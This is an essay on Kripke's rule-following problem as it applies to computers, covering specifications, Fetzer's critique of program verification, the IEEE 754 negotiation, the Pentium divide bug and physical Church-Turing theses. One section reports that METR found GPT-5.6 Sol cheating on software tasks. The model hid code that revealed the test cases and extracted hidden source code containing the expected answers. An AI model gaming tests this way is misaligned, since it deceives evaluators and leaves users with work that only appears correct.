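Warren has a separate reply to the problem of large numbers. As Reiland explains, he thinks that people have complex dispositions made up of simple ones. The method of addition taught in schools shows how this might work. In each column there are two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn. The sum 68 + 57 uses three of them, if we treat an empty space as 0:

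| Column | Digits | Carry received | Digit written | Carry passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 and 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A woman who reliably responds to these 200 cases and then moves one column to the left doesn't need a separate disposition for 68 + 57. If we apply the 200 entries repeatedly until there are no digits or carries left, they determine the sum of any two numbers.

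This also weakens Boghossian's objection, at least for addition. With pencil and paper, the woman only has to remember one carry at a time, and the billionth column is no harder than the third. She would need an enormous amount of paper and time, but not a larger brain. So imagining that she keeps going is more like moving the glass to Alpha Centauri than like turning her into Carlsen.

The sceptic can still ask what "repeatedly" means. Perhaps the woman is disposed to *requeat* the procedure, which means applying the table to each column up to some enormous number of columns and then writing 5. If she had to interpret "repeat" as an instruction, this would be as good a challenge as the one about quounting. But the composition reply concerns what she does when she reaches a column and finds two digits and a carry. To requeat, she would have to respond differently to the same digits and carry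 in a very late column. Something in her or on the paper would then have to register how far she had got, and the two-state adding machine has nothing that counts columns.

A better reply for the sceptic is that each column adds a little wear, blunting the pencil or ageing the machine's transistors, and that after enough columns the machine will write wrong digits or stop. If we include everything the machine is physically disposed to do, its dispositions do change in the late columns. We leave these changes out because we think of wear as interfering with addition, and Kripke has already asked what entitles us to think of it that way.

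We can try to avoid the problem with a relay in which a new machine handles each column. Each machine reads two digits and a carry, writes a digit and passes its carry to the next machine. No machine works long enough to wear out, so we can predict what the relay will write from what new machines do, assuming only that there is always another machine.

This doesn't seem to presuppose addition, because the same assumption gives different results for different machines. If every machine has a cut carry wire, the relay makes Smith's mistake. If every machine contains a counter that changes its behaviour after a certain column, and passes the count along, the relay computes something like quaddition. So the difference between these functions comes from the machines, not from our imagining more of them. If the 8-bit adder has an output for the last carry, a relay of such adders can add numbers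 of any length. If it doesn't, the relay adds each group of eight bits separately, and we have less reason to say that the original circuit was an adder that ran out of room.

The sceptic can ask why we should use a relay of new machines, rather than one ageing machine, to work out what a single machine computes. The relay separates how a machine responds to digits from how long it lasts. Someone explaining why the machine's sums are right needs to know how it responds to digits, whereas its durability matters to someone writing its guarantee. Our reason for ignoring wear therefore depends on what we want to explain. But that reason would be just as good for someone working alone, and once we ignore wear, the machine's structure determines which function it computes.

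### Can a few basic instructions settle everything else?

The philosophical dispute about machines is partly about circularity. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler 1987) takes Kripke's charge to be roughly that nobody can say, without arguing in a circle, that a physical system realises a particular function with an infinite domain. Stabler replied that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account of computing is enough to meet this charge and to save functionalism.

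Three decades later, Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, still considered the problem unsolved and warned that without a solution we may never know what computers are. He treated a computation as a path that can branch at each step, because the machine may work normally or break down. What counts as a breakdown in computing one function may count as normal in computing another, so the number of candidate functions grows rapidly with the number of steps. He thought that the problem leaves no source of evidence at all, unlike an ordinary doubt that further evidence could remove.

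The candidate functions aren't all equally good descriptions of how the machine works, even though we can always find one for which a given breakdown would be the correct behaviour. Suppose the two-state machine writes a wrong digit in its millionth column because a transistor has failed. A program that requires that digit must include some way of telling the millionth column from the others, and nothing in the machine does this unless we count the ageing of the transistor as a step in the program. Kripke can say that physics doesn't forbid counting it, but the resulting program would be a poor guide to how the next machine from the same factory will behave.

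Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, also tries to get from a few basic operations to everything else, although he says he is not trying to answer the sceptic. He asks how we could extend an answer that works for some words to the rest of language. Several philosophers have proposed such partial answers, which cover only names and natural kinds, for example, or only words such as "milk" and "danger" that are connected with our evolutionary history.

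He assumes that a computer could in principle work out whether a given word applies in a given case. By the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine could then do so too, and it needs only a handful of basic instructions, such as scanning or erasing a symbol and moving the head. So if we can describe these instructions using only words whose meanings are already settled, we can use those words to write rules for applying every other word. The sceptic couldn't reinterpret those rules, because every word in them would already have a definite meaning.

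Sprevak says that his assumption about what a computer could work out does not give the basic instructions a definite meaning. The sceptic can still suggest that "scan" means *squan*, which is the same as scanning except that the answer is 5 when the symbol is "57". Sprevak also concedes that we would have to find out which rules people follow, since they probably don't decide what "plus" means by counting marbles.

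Kripke's problem about machines would remain even if we granted Sprevak his basic instructions. Sprevak claims that if the words in a set of instructions have definite meanings, then what it takes to follow them is also definite. But we can know exactly what a program requires without knowing whether a worn calculator is running that program with errors or running a different program correctly. The two-state machine gives us more evidence than the text of a program does, because we can examine how its parts respond to each pair of digits.

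### Why not choose the simplest function?

Kripke rejected the proposal that the woman and the calculator both compute the simplest function that roughly fits their answers, which would favour addition over quaddition. Burgess reports Kripke's complaint that nobody had properly worked out the required measure of simplicity. If we use a measure that people find natural, we have to say what they mean by "simple", and the sceptic can reinterpret that word too. Counting the instructions in a program alone doesn't avoid this problem, because a program for addition might be longer than one for quaddition in a language that has quaddition as a basic instruction.

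Kripke also objects that the woman doesn't look for the simplest explanation of her past answers to find out what she means. She can say straight away that 125 fits what she meant.

David Lewis suggested in 1983 that some properties are more *natural* than others, regardless of what people find simple. Adding means doing the same thing in every case, while quadding requires a switch at 57. As Lewis put it, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Since nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to switch, he concluded that she means addition. Burgess, who finds the proposal incredible, compares it to tapping a crystal with a hammer. Our taps touch only a small part of the surface, but the crystal splits along one of its own planes. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in laws of nature.

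Lewis's proposal seems more promising for calculators than for people. A calculator couldn't find out which function it computes by comparing how natural the candidates are, but it doesn't have to know. Naturalness is much less help with the 8-bit adder, because addition modulo 256 is also a natural function, which mathematicians study for its own sake. It matches the adder's output for every pair of inputs, while ordinary addition matches it for only about half. If we prefer ordinary addition because it is simpler, we have to say how many wrong answers we would accept for a gain in simplicity.

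### Kripke's appeal to the community

The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf begins by conceding to the sceptic that no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant addition. But people still have good uses for sentences like "Jones means addition by 'plus'", and Kripke thinks we should look at when they are entitled to say them.

The community may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. He can make mistakes, as long as they are not bizarre and he seems to be following the usual procedure. The practice is useful because, for example, someone who wants five apples needs to know which grocers will count as she expects. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, contrasts sentences that state facts with sentences that project the speaker's attitudes. On the usual reading of Kripke,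 "Jones means addition" doesn't state a fact.

The community matters because a person alone has nobody to correct her. In *Man as the Measure*, Pears asks whether Robinson Crusoe might have begun to misuse words during his years alone without noticing. Other people might have noticed, as they would if he began to answer 5.

This is probably the strongest argument for thinking that a machine computes a function only because people have agreed about it. However, the agreement Kripke describes arises when people learn to add from a limited number of examples and then find that they give the same answers to new questions. Nobody proposed in advance that 68 + 57 should be 125. This agreement also isn't obviously a convention in Lewis's sense, since people who gave 5 for 68 + 57 wouldn't find 5 apples after putting 68 apples and 57 apples in one box.

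Appealing to the community's dispositions to single out addition raises the sceptic's original problem again, because a community is also finite. All its members together will only ever consider finitely many sums, and some quaddition-like function agrees with addition on all of them. A whole community can also make the same mistake, which would be impossible if correctness were whatever its members are disposed to say.

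The problem is especially serious for a conventionalist who follows Lewis, because Lewis defines conventions as regularities in what people do. Suppose two functions differ only for numbers that nobody will ever write down or enter into a machine. A community that uses one function will do exactly the same things as a community that uses the other, so they have the same convention. If people adopted a definition of addition that mentions all numbers, the sceptic would ask what they mean by "all".

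Kripke can reply that he never offered the community's dispositions as the missing fact, since he had already conceded that there isn't one. This avoids the objection, but it leaves his solution without a fact that makes the calculator an adder. The solution gives conditions under which people are entitled to call it one, and they are equally entitled if a rival function differs from addition only for numbers larger than any they will ever use.

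Boghossian and others argue that even this is unstable. When we say that Jones means addition, our own words must have a standard of correct use, and the sceptic can ask what settles that standard. The rule might be to say this of people who agree with their neighbours, or of people who agree with their neighbours until the year 2100 and disagree with them afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone who denies that there are facts about meaning cannot choose between these rules by appealing to a fact about the speaker or the community. If no such fact exists, it isn't clear what people are entitled to say about Jones.

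It may also be unclear whose agreement counts. Buechner asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves the question open. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, accept that rule-following depends on a community, but point out that there may be no widely agreed community to judge whether a person or an AI system is following ethical rules properly. This difficulty is easy to miss in arithmetic because almost everyone agrees on the answers.

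George Wilson drew a different lesson from Kripke. He thinks that there are facts about meaning, but that what we mean by a word is settled only over time, not by a standard that people fixed in advance for every case. If the same is true of the 8-bit adder, it may not yet be settled whether a larger machine should keep the ninth bit or discard it, and later engineers may settle this when they build one. Critics reply that correctness might then depend on whatever people happen to decide, and that the sceptic's challenge applies to Wilson's account as well. Later decisions may also settle less about machines than about words. If an adder already passes on its last carry, engineers who connect a thousand such adders in a row will get correct sums, whether or not they agreed beforehand to call it addition.

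## Who decides what counts as a correct computation?

Before engineers build a chip, they agree on a written specification of what it should do, and they reject the chip if its outputs differ. For some specifications, we know who took part, what they argued about and how the vote went.

### Specifications and theories

Kripke argued that physics doesn't determine which of a machine's outputs are breakdowns. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) explains how a specification can settle this. His example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. By itself, this definition only relates three numbers. It becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over a program, so that any output that conflicts with it counts as a mistake.

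The program in Turner's example uses Euclid's method. It divides the first number by the second. If there is a remainder, it divides the second number by that remainder, and it continues in this way until nothing is left over. It then outputs the last number it divided by. Given 18 and 12, it gets a remainder of 6, divides 12 by 6, and outputs 6.

Suppose a program run on 18 and 12 outputs 3 instead of 6. If the definition of the greatest common divisor is our specification, we look for a fault in the program and repair it. But suppose we had found the program written in a language we didn't know, and had guessed after a few runs that it computed the greatest common divisor. The definition would then be our theory of the program, and an output of 3 would refute it. We would leave the program alone and look for another function. The definition, program and output are the same in both cases.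 For Turner, whether we are prepared to change the program or the definition depends on somebody's intention.

A specification can itself be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a hierarchy that runs from the customer's intention through the specification, the algorithm, the program and the machine code to the physical execution. Each level sets the standard for the one below. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify errors by levels of this kind and conclude that malfunction is only one type. If a shopkeeper asks for a machine to total bills and the engineer specifies addition modulo 256, the 8-bit adder is working correctly when it gives 44 for 200 + 100, and the mistake is in the engineer's specification.

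Engineers therefore sometimes change the specification and keep the machine. Turner says they usually begin with something like a theory of what their clients want, and test it in interviews and focus groups. Once the theory stops changing, they treat it as a specification. He describes this step with a phrase from Wittgenstein, saying that an empirical claim has "hardened into a rule".

### Fetzer's objection to proofs about programs

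A mathematician can prove that Euclid's program gives the greatest common divisor for every pair of numbers, though nobody could test them all. In the 1980s, governments began to ask for such proofs for computers on which lives or secrets depended. The philosopher James Fetzer objected in *Program verification* (1988) that this rests on a confusion between algorithms and programs running on machines. He argued that we can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but a running program is part of a physical system, and we can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience. He concluded that no proof can guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

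Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had called programming "an exact science" because deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it. Barwise quoted this passage in his account of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). A reader wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment", which described where the program is executed. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the actual machine or a mathematical model of it. Fetzer is right if Hoare meant the machine, but if Hoare meant the model, the proof is possible, though only as useful as the model is accurate.

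In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in their field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had claimed exactly that. He also narrowed the disagreement by saying that he had never called verification useless, and objected only to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

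Barwise reports that other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, argued that we can close the gap between proof and machine by describing a computer down to its logic gates, because at that level the difference between a physical AND gate and the function AND is too small to matter. They are right that engineers can predict very reliably what a gate will do. But even with the most detailed description of a gate, somebody still has to decide which voltages count as 1, and that decision determines whether to compare the gate with AND or with OR.

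Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is true whatever happens, we can prove in one step that the running program meets it. This does show that we can prove something about a physical machine, but the same proof works for any physical object, including a rock. A specification is useful only if it rules out some outputs, and a proof that a chip will never produce those outputs relies on premises about the chip that might be false.

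Barwise's own answer is that Fetzer has described a limit of all applied mathematics. Astronomers can't prove where a planet will be next year without assuming that their model fits the planet, but they still predict eclipses. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, similarly thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. He asked a colleague what was left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions have all been mathematically verified. The colleague's list included code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is the one its designers intended.

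The last item matters most for deciding what counts as correct. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that anybody wanted what the specification describes. Barwise remarks that many bugs come from situations and users the designers did not foresee. He thinks modelling the solar system is easy compared with modelling a program's user.

People have also disagreed about what counts as a proof. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, describes a lawsuit over VIPER, a microprocessor that came with a claim of mathematical proof. Charter Technologies sued the British Ministry of Defence, and they disputed whether the reasoning that connected the chip's design to its specification could be called a "proof". Charter went bankrupt before a court could rule. In 1991 the ministry issued a standard that favored "formal proof",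 in which every line follows from earlier lines or axioms by fixed logical rules, over "rigorous argument" of the kind found in scientific journals. A ministry can decide which of these it will accept from a supplier, and even which logical rules to allow, but it can't decide whether a particular line follows by those rules.

### The negotiation of IEEE 754

The best-documented agreement about correct computation concerns *floating-point arithmetic*, which computers use for quantities that are not whole numbers. It resembles scientific notation. The basic format that most chips now share uses 32 bits for each number, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the digits. Because 32 bits can represent only finitely many numbers, most real numbers cannot be represented exactly. Designers have to decide what a chip should do when a result falls between two representable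 numbers, when it is too large or too close to zero, and when someone divides zero by zero.

Manufacturers used to decide separately what counted as a correct computation. According to Intel, before 1985 different microprocessors often gave different answers to the same calculation. MacKenzie cites a compound-interest problem for which four types of calculator gave four different answers, ranging from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18. On some machines, dividing a number by one changed it.

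Around 1977 Intel began to design a floating-point chip and consulted William Kahan, a Berkeley mathematician who collected anomalies in computer arithmetic to embarrass manufacturers into reform. That September, a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) started work on a common standard. It decided against approving every arithmetic already in wide use, and the choice came down to two. One was the arithmetic of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose minicomputers were very popular with scientists. Kahan, his student Jerome Coonen and Harold Stone of IBM proposed the other, which was close to what Intel was already building.

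The two sides disagreed mainly about *underflow*, which happens when a result is too close to zero for the ordinary format. In Kahan's proposal, the smallest ordinary positive number was 2<sup>−126</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>−38</sup>. DEC's rule, *flush to zero*, replaced such results with zero. Kahan's rule, *gradual underflow*, filled the gap between zero and the smallest ordinary number with extra numbers that have fewer significant digits.

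Suppose *X* is 2<sup>−126</sup> and *Y* is one and a half times as large. If we subtract *X* from *Y* and then add *X* again, we should get *Y* back:

| | *Y* − *X* | (*Y* − *X*) + *X* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 2<sup>−127</sup> | *Y* |
| Flush to zero | 0 | *X* |
| Gradual underflow | 2<sup>−127</sup> | *Y* |

Kahan's supporters found such cases compelling, but DEC's supporters could point to cases that were awkward for his scheme. If a program multiplies one of the extra numbers by a large number, the result may look ordinary although hardly any of its digits are correct. The draft standard included an error signal to catch this, but a critic noticed that multiplying one tiny number by 5 or 8 would set off the signal, while multiplying it by 6 would not. Gradual underflow was also more complicated, and so more expensive and perhaps slower. MacKenzie concludes that there was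 no wholly compelling way to prove either scheme superior.

Kahan's side won the two-thirds majority it needed in the spring of 1980, and the IEEE's standards board approved the result, IEEE 754, in 1985. MacKenzie gives several reasons for the victory. Kahan was persuasive, and one of his students built a circuit board that performed gradual underflow on DEC's own machine. An expert whom DEC had hired to investigate gave the idea qualified support. Geography may also have helped, since most active committee members came from the San Francisco Bay Area and DEC was in Massachusetts. In *IEEE 754* (Severance 1998), Kahan describes the standard as a case in which "sleaze did not triumph". According to MacKenzie, others deny that the best arithmetic won and attribute the outcome to chance.

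### Is the standard a convention in Lewis's sense?

IEEE 754 meets most of Lewis's conditions. According to Coonen's *An Implementation Guide to a Proposed Standard for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, it was meant to give programmers a uniform environment, and providing one is a coordination problem. As more programs relied on the standard, manufacturers had more reason to follow it, because their customers would otherwise have to rewrite those programs. If flush to zero had won the vote, programmers and manufacturers would have adopted it in the same way. Everyone concerned could read the published text and knew that others could too.

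The condition that everyone has roughly the same preferences is harder to meet. In 1977 each company wanted a standard close to its own products, because the losers would have to abandon years of work or risk losing customers. Lewis's residents of Oberlin hardly cared which caller rang back, whereas DEC had strong views about underflow. The negotiation was therefore closer to a bargain. The result became a convention only later, when so much software depended on it that even people who disliked gradual underflow had reason to use it. The convention still did not cover everyone, and MacKenzie noted in the 1990s that most supercomputers, mainframes and minicomputers did not claim to comply with the standard.

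A standards document is also different from the convention it describes. Kearfott (2015), in *The IEEE 754-2008 Floating Point Standard and its Pending Revision*, warned that the then-current version of the standard would expire in 2018 unless a working group reviewed it. If it had expired, chips would presumably have kept handling numbers the same way, because existing programs relied on them to do so.

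The committee also did not vote on everything the standard depends on. Its members chose between flush to zero and gradual underflow, but they could not choose whether flush to zero would turn *Y* into *X* in the example above. Both sides accepted each other's awkward cases as calculations but disagreed about how much those cases mattered.

### What was wrong with the Pentium?

*A Conversation with William Kahan* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1997) recounts how the Associated Press called Kahan for an explanation in the autumn of 1994, when news broke of a floating-point bug in Intel's Pentium processor. A design mistake made the chip give wrong answers to some divisions, so even a new, undamaged Pentium had the fault. Every transistor in it obeyed the laws of physics, but the chip was faulty because it did not meet the standard for division that Intel and its customers expected.

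Part of that standard was settled by agreement, and part was not. Suppose a chip divides 1 by 3 in the 32-bit format. The binary digits of one third never end, so the chip has to return a nearby number instead. The two nearest in the format are about 0.33333331 and 0.33333334. Under the usual rule in IEEE 754, the chip returns the nearer one, 0.33333334. The committee could have told manufacturers to cut off the extra digits instead, which gives 0.33333331. Programmers could have worked with that rule as long as all chips followed it.

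A chip with a faulty divider might return 0.3332 when it divides 1 by 3. Neither rounding rule allows this answer. The committee never voted that 1 divided by 3 is one third, and did not need to. If it had voted to accept 0.3332, the chip would have complied with the standard, but anyone who used it to divide £1,000,000 equally among three people would still have had £400 left over.

So people decide by convention which of two nearby numbers a chip should return, but which numbers are nearby is a matter of arithmetic. People also had to decide that this part of the chip was for dividing. Without that decision, 0.3332 would be a correct value of some other function, though probably not a useful one.

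### Does a function always need a user?

The people who made and bought the Pentium gave its divider its purpose. One view is that every function depends on users in this way. A corkscrew, for example, has the function of opening bottles only for someone who can grip and turn it. People who can't still call it a corkscrew because that is the conventional name, but the convention exists because corkscrews work for most people. On this view, the convention depends on usefulness, and both depend on there being users. Wiggershaus (2025) makes a related claim about computers in *Mind the Gap*. He argues that implementation depends on human agents and is a relation among three things, whereas the simple mapping account includes only the physical system and the abstract computation.

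The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stronger requirement from Duncan, whose definition of an artefact includes a community that recognises what it is for. This seems too strong, because a castaway's fish trap has a purpose, and can fail at it, before anyone else has seen it.

Brains are harder to account for if functions need users. If a brain's function is to plan and predict, we have to say who uses it for that. We could say the animal does, but we can't tell from a list of the animal's particles and their movements which collections of particles are users. If we say nobody does, we need some other source for the function.

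Natural selection is the usual candidate for a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on convention. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The thumping noise hearts make contributed nothing, so the heart's function is to pump, and a heart that stops pumping has failed even if no doctor ever examines it. The mechanistic account, which ties computation to purpose, could use the same kind of history to define errors in brains. Suppose an animal finds its way home by keeping a running total of its steps, and that it has this ability because ancestors with accurate totals got home more often. If it loses count, it has made an error, even though nobody specified or agreed on what it should compute.

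But history doesn't always determine which function the animal computes. As Buechner argued, selection can't favour addition over a function that differs from it only for journeys longer than any ancestor made. Selection also favours survival, which doesn't always require accuracy. If predators wait at the entrance to the nest, animals whose totals are slightly wrong might live longer because they stop a little early and look around. We could then say that the animal computes a modified total correctly, or that it counts its steps incorrectly and benefits from the mistake. Its ancestors' survival supports both descriptions equally. Selection can therefore supply a standard of success without a user, but more than one description of the computation may fit that standard.

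### Scoring a model that cheats

People who test AI models have to decide what counts as a correct solution, and their decision can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

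The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

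METR usually counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

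The three estimates come from the same runs. As with the shopkeeper's adder, the intention and the specification differ. If the automatic tests are the specification, a cheating run that passes them is a success. But METR intended the model to solve the problem, and the run failed to do that. A company that wants working software has good reason to judge the run by METR's intention, since code that only passes the tests is no use to its customers. Someone worried about break-ins may be more interested in the exploits, which take a skill of their own.

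People's interests can therefore determine which number is worth reporting, but whether the model extracted the hidden source code is a fact about the run. Cases where a task's instructions don't mention a shortcut are less clear. METR believes the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The wording also affects what an evaluator can fairly call cheating, because part of METR's definition depends on what the task forbids.

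## Is it a fact about physics that physical computers compute only computable functions?

Engineers can write a specification that no machine will ever meet, such as one for a chip that solves the halting problem. No Turing machine can solve it, but it doesn't follow that no chip can, because a chip is a physical object and a Turing machine is an abstract one.

People often cite the Church-Turing thesis as the reason physical computers compute only computable functions, but the original thesis is only about what a human clerk can calculate by following rules. It leaves open whether someone could compute more by using a physical system such as a black hole or a lump of uranium.

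### Three claims about physical systems

In 1985 Stephen Wolfram and the physicist David Deutsch each proposed a physical version of the thesis. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three such versions, building on work by Piccinini:

- The *modest* thesis is that every function computed by a physical computing system is computable.
- The *bold* thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, computer or not, as accurately as anyone likes.
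- The *super-bold* thesis is that a Turing machine can also answer every question about how a physical system behaves, including questions about its whole future.

The bold thesis implies the modest one, and the super-bold thesis implies both. A Turing machine might be able to predict every planet's position on any given date but not whether the solar system will ever fly apart, because the second question covers infinitely many dates. Copeland and Shagrir point out that if the super-bold thesis is true, the universe cannot supply enough memory for a universal machine. If it could, whether that machine ever halts would be an uncomputable fact about a physical system.

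The modest thesis is about computers, so it could survive even if the bold thesis failed, provided that the uncomputable process was not a computation. Standard quantum computers are not counterexamples to the modest thesis, because they can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't, although they may solve some problems much faster.

### Gandy's theorem

In 1980, Robin Gandy tried to extend Turing's argument from human clerks to machines. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) explains that the original argument wasn't enough because Turing assumed that a clerk writes one symbol at a time. In a system like Rule 110, every cell in the row updates at once, and the row can be any length.

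Gandy made two physical assumptions, that a machine's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light. Together they limit how many other parts can affect a given part in one step, because only so many fit within the distance a signal can cover. He then stated four principles, which are roughly as follows:

1. A fixed rule takes each state of the machine to the next.
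2. There is a limit to how complex the structure of a state can be, for example how many layers of parts within parts it has.
3. The machine consists of a limited number of types of basic part, though it may have any number of each.
4. What a part does next depends only on its immediate neighbourhood.

Rule 110 satisfies all four principles. A Turing machine can simulate it by keeping a copy of the old row and computing the new cells one by one, which takes longer but gives the same result. Gandy proved the much harder general result that any machine satisfying his principles computes only computable functions, even if many of its parts work on the same region at once.

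Dresner (2008) complained that nobody asks why a thesis about clerks fits physical systems so well. Gandy's theorem suggests that this is partly because a clerk and a machine made of many small parts both work by local steps of a limited number of kinds.

The theorem is mathematical, but whether a given machine satisfies the principles is a question for physics. Newton's physics sets no limit on how fast or how small a machine's parts can be. It therefore seems to allow a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which builds a still smaller and faster one, and so on, so that the series completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such a machine could solve the halting problem. We can't build one because matter consists of atoms, a fact that can't be derived from any theorem about Turing machines.

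### An endless computation that ends in an hour

According to the theory of relativity, two clocks can run at different rates if they move differently or if gravity is stronger near one of them. In a 1987 lecture, Itamar Pitowsky imagined a mathematician desperate to know whether Fermat's last theorem was true. The theorem, then unproved, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x<sup>n</sup>* + *y<sup>n</sup>* = *z<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. The mathematician boards a satellite with extreme acceleration while his students, then their students, and so on, check one case after another on Earth. Only a finite time passes for him while an infinite time passes on Earth.

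Istvan Németi and his colleagues designed a more realistic version, in which a computer on Earth runs a program while a traveller flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. Before leaving, the traveller writes down 0, for "never halts". If the program halts, the computer sends a signal, and the traveller changes the 0 to 1. As the traveller approaches the edge of the black hole, the computer's clock runs ever faster relative to the traveller's, without limit. After perhaps an hour on the traveller's clock, infinite time has passed on the computer's, so if no signal has arrived, the program never halts. Németi believes that a traveller on a carefully chosen path could survive and use the answer.

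Copeland and colleagues argue that this machine respects both of Gandy's physical assumptions but escapes his theorem because it violates an assumption hidden in his first principle, that each state follows from the one just before it. The traveller's final state is 0 because no signal ever came. The computer on Earth never stops, so it has no last step that could come just before that final state. The starting conditions still determine the result, so the machine is deterministic in the ordinary sense.

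Whether it would be *computing* depends on the account of computation. Copeland and colleagues think it would be computing on several accounts, including Shagrir's and the mechanistic account. They think it would not be if computing means carrying out an algorithm in the classical sense, because no step of such an algorithm comes after infinitely many others.

Physicists and philosophers have raised several practical objections. Signals gain energy as they fall towards the black hole and might destroy the traveller. The computer may need unlimited memory, and so perhaps unlimited matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a machine made of that much matter and running forever will malfunction with probability 1. Németi's group has replied to many such objections. For example, they propose dealing with breakdowns by using many machines that reproduce and check one another, though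 these seem to need even more resources. Nobody yet knows whether our universe has the kind of regions required.

### Random digits

In the other main candidate, which is much simpler, a detector beside a radioactive sample records 1 for each second in which at least one atom decays and 0 otherwise. If the decays are truly random and continue forever, the sequence is uncomputable with probability 1.

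This is because all the computable sequences can be put in a numbered list, as the Turing machines can. The chance that the detector's digits match the first sequence on the list shrinks towards zero as the digits accumulate, so the chance of matching it forever is zero. The same is true of every other sequence on the list, and these chances add up to zero.

But a real sample would eventually run out of atoms. The detector would then record only 0s, and a sequence that ends in endless 0s is computable. The example therefore needs an unlimited supply of fresh atoms. Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open question whether the universe contains, or could contain, an unlimited source of truly random digits.

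They also disagree about what such a source would show. Copeland thinks that a digital computer connected to one would be a counterexample even to the modest thesis, but Shagrir denies that the computer would be computing the sequence. Shagrir's position seems more natural, because a function gives one output for each input. Someone who reads the detector's hundredth digit may get 0 today and 1 if they repeat the experiment tomorrow. Turing remarked that a machine with a random element can do more than a Turing machine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't mean it can compute more.

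### Must a computation be usable?

In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (2011), Piccinini defended the modest thesis by proposing that a physical process is relevant to it only if a finite observer could use the process to obtain the values of a function they wanted. *On Computation* (2013), a critic's blog post, quotes his explanation that finite observers are human beings and other intelligent beings "of similarly bounded capacities". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions:

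- observers can read the inputs and outputs without error;
- a rule that someone can state independently of the process links outputs to inputs;
- users can repeat the process;
- users can choose the input;
- someone could physically construct the system;
- the system does not break down before it finishes.

The random source fails the second, third and fourth conditions. Another supposed counterexample is a rod whose exact length, written in binary, has 1 as its *n*th digit if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Physicists usually treat lengths as real numbers, so such a rod could exist in theory. But nobody can read infinitely many digits from a rod, and nobody could cut it to the right length without already knowing which programs halt. The same objection applies to neural networks that could compute more than Turing machines if the strengths of their connections had infinitely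 precise, uncomputable values. As with the wall that plays chess, someone would have to work out the answers before using the device.

The first four conditions are a stipulation about the word "computation", so an unrepeatable process is excluded by definition, not by experiment. Piccinini makes this stipulation because people want computation to answer questions they have chosen in advance. But someone who needs secret keys for encrypting messages may prefer the radioactive sample because no rule predicts its output.

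But the stipulation doesn't make the modest thesis true by definition, because the rule in the second condition can be uncomputable, like the one that defines the halting problem. The traveller's machine seems to meet the first four conditions, at least if a traveller could make the trip more than once. If the machine is impossible, it is because it fails the last two conditions, which depend on physics. Piccinini accepts this, and wrote in *Deflating Hypercomputation* that someone may one day find a usable scheme for computing uncomputable functions, though he didn't expect this to happen.

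Schmitz, in *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation*, argues that the fifth condition risks circularity. To know which computers people could build, we must first know which physical operations they can reliably carry out, but we also need to know this to say which operations a computer could use. Schmitz thinks Piccinini avoids the circle by tacitly assuming that people build things in steps that a Turing machine could specify. He considers this a good default, but warns that it may make the modest thesis look safer than it is. The circularity is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive what people can build from a definition, but less so for engineers, who can find out by trying and then use what they have built to make better tools.

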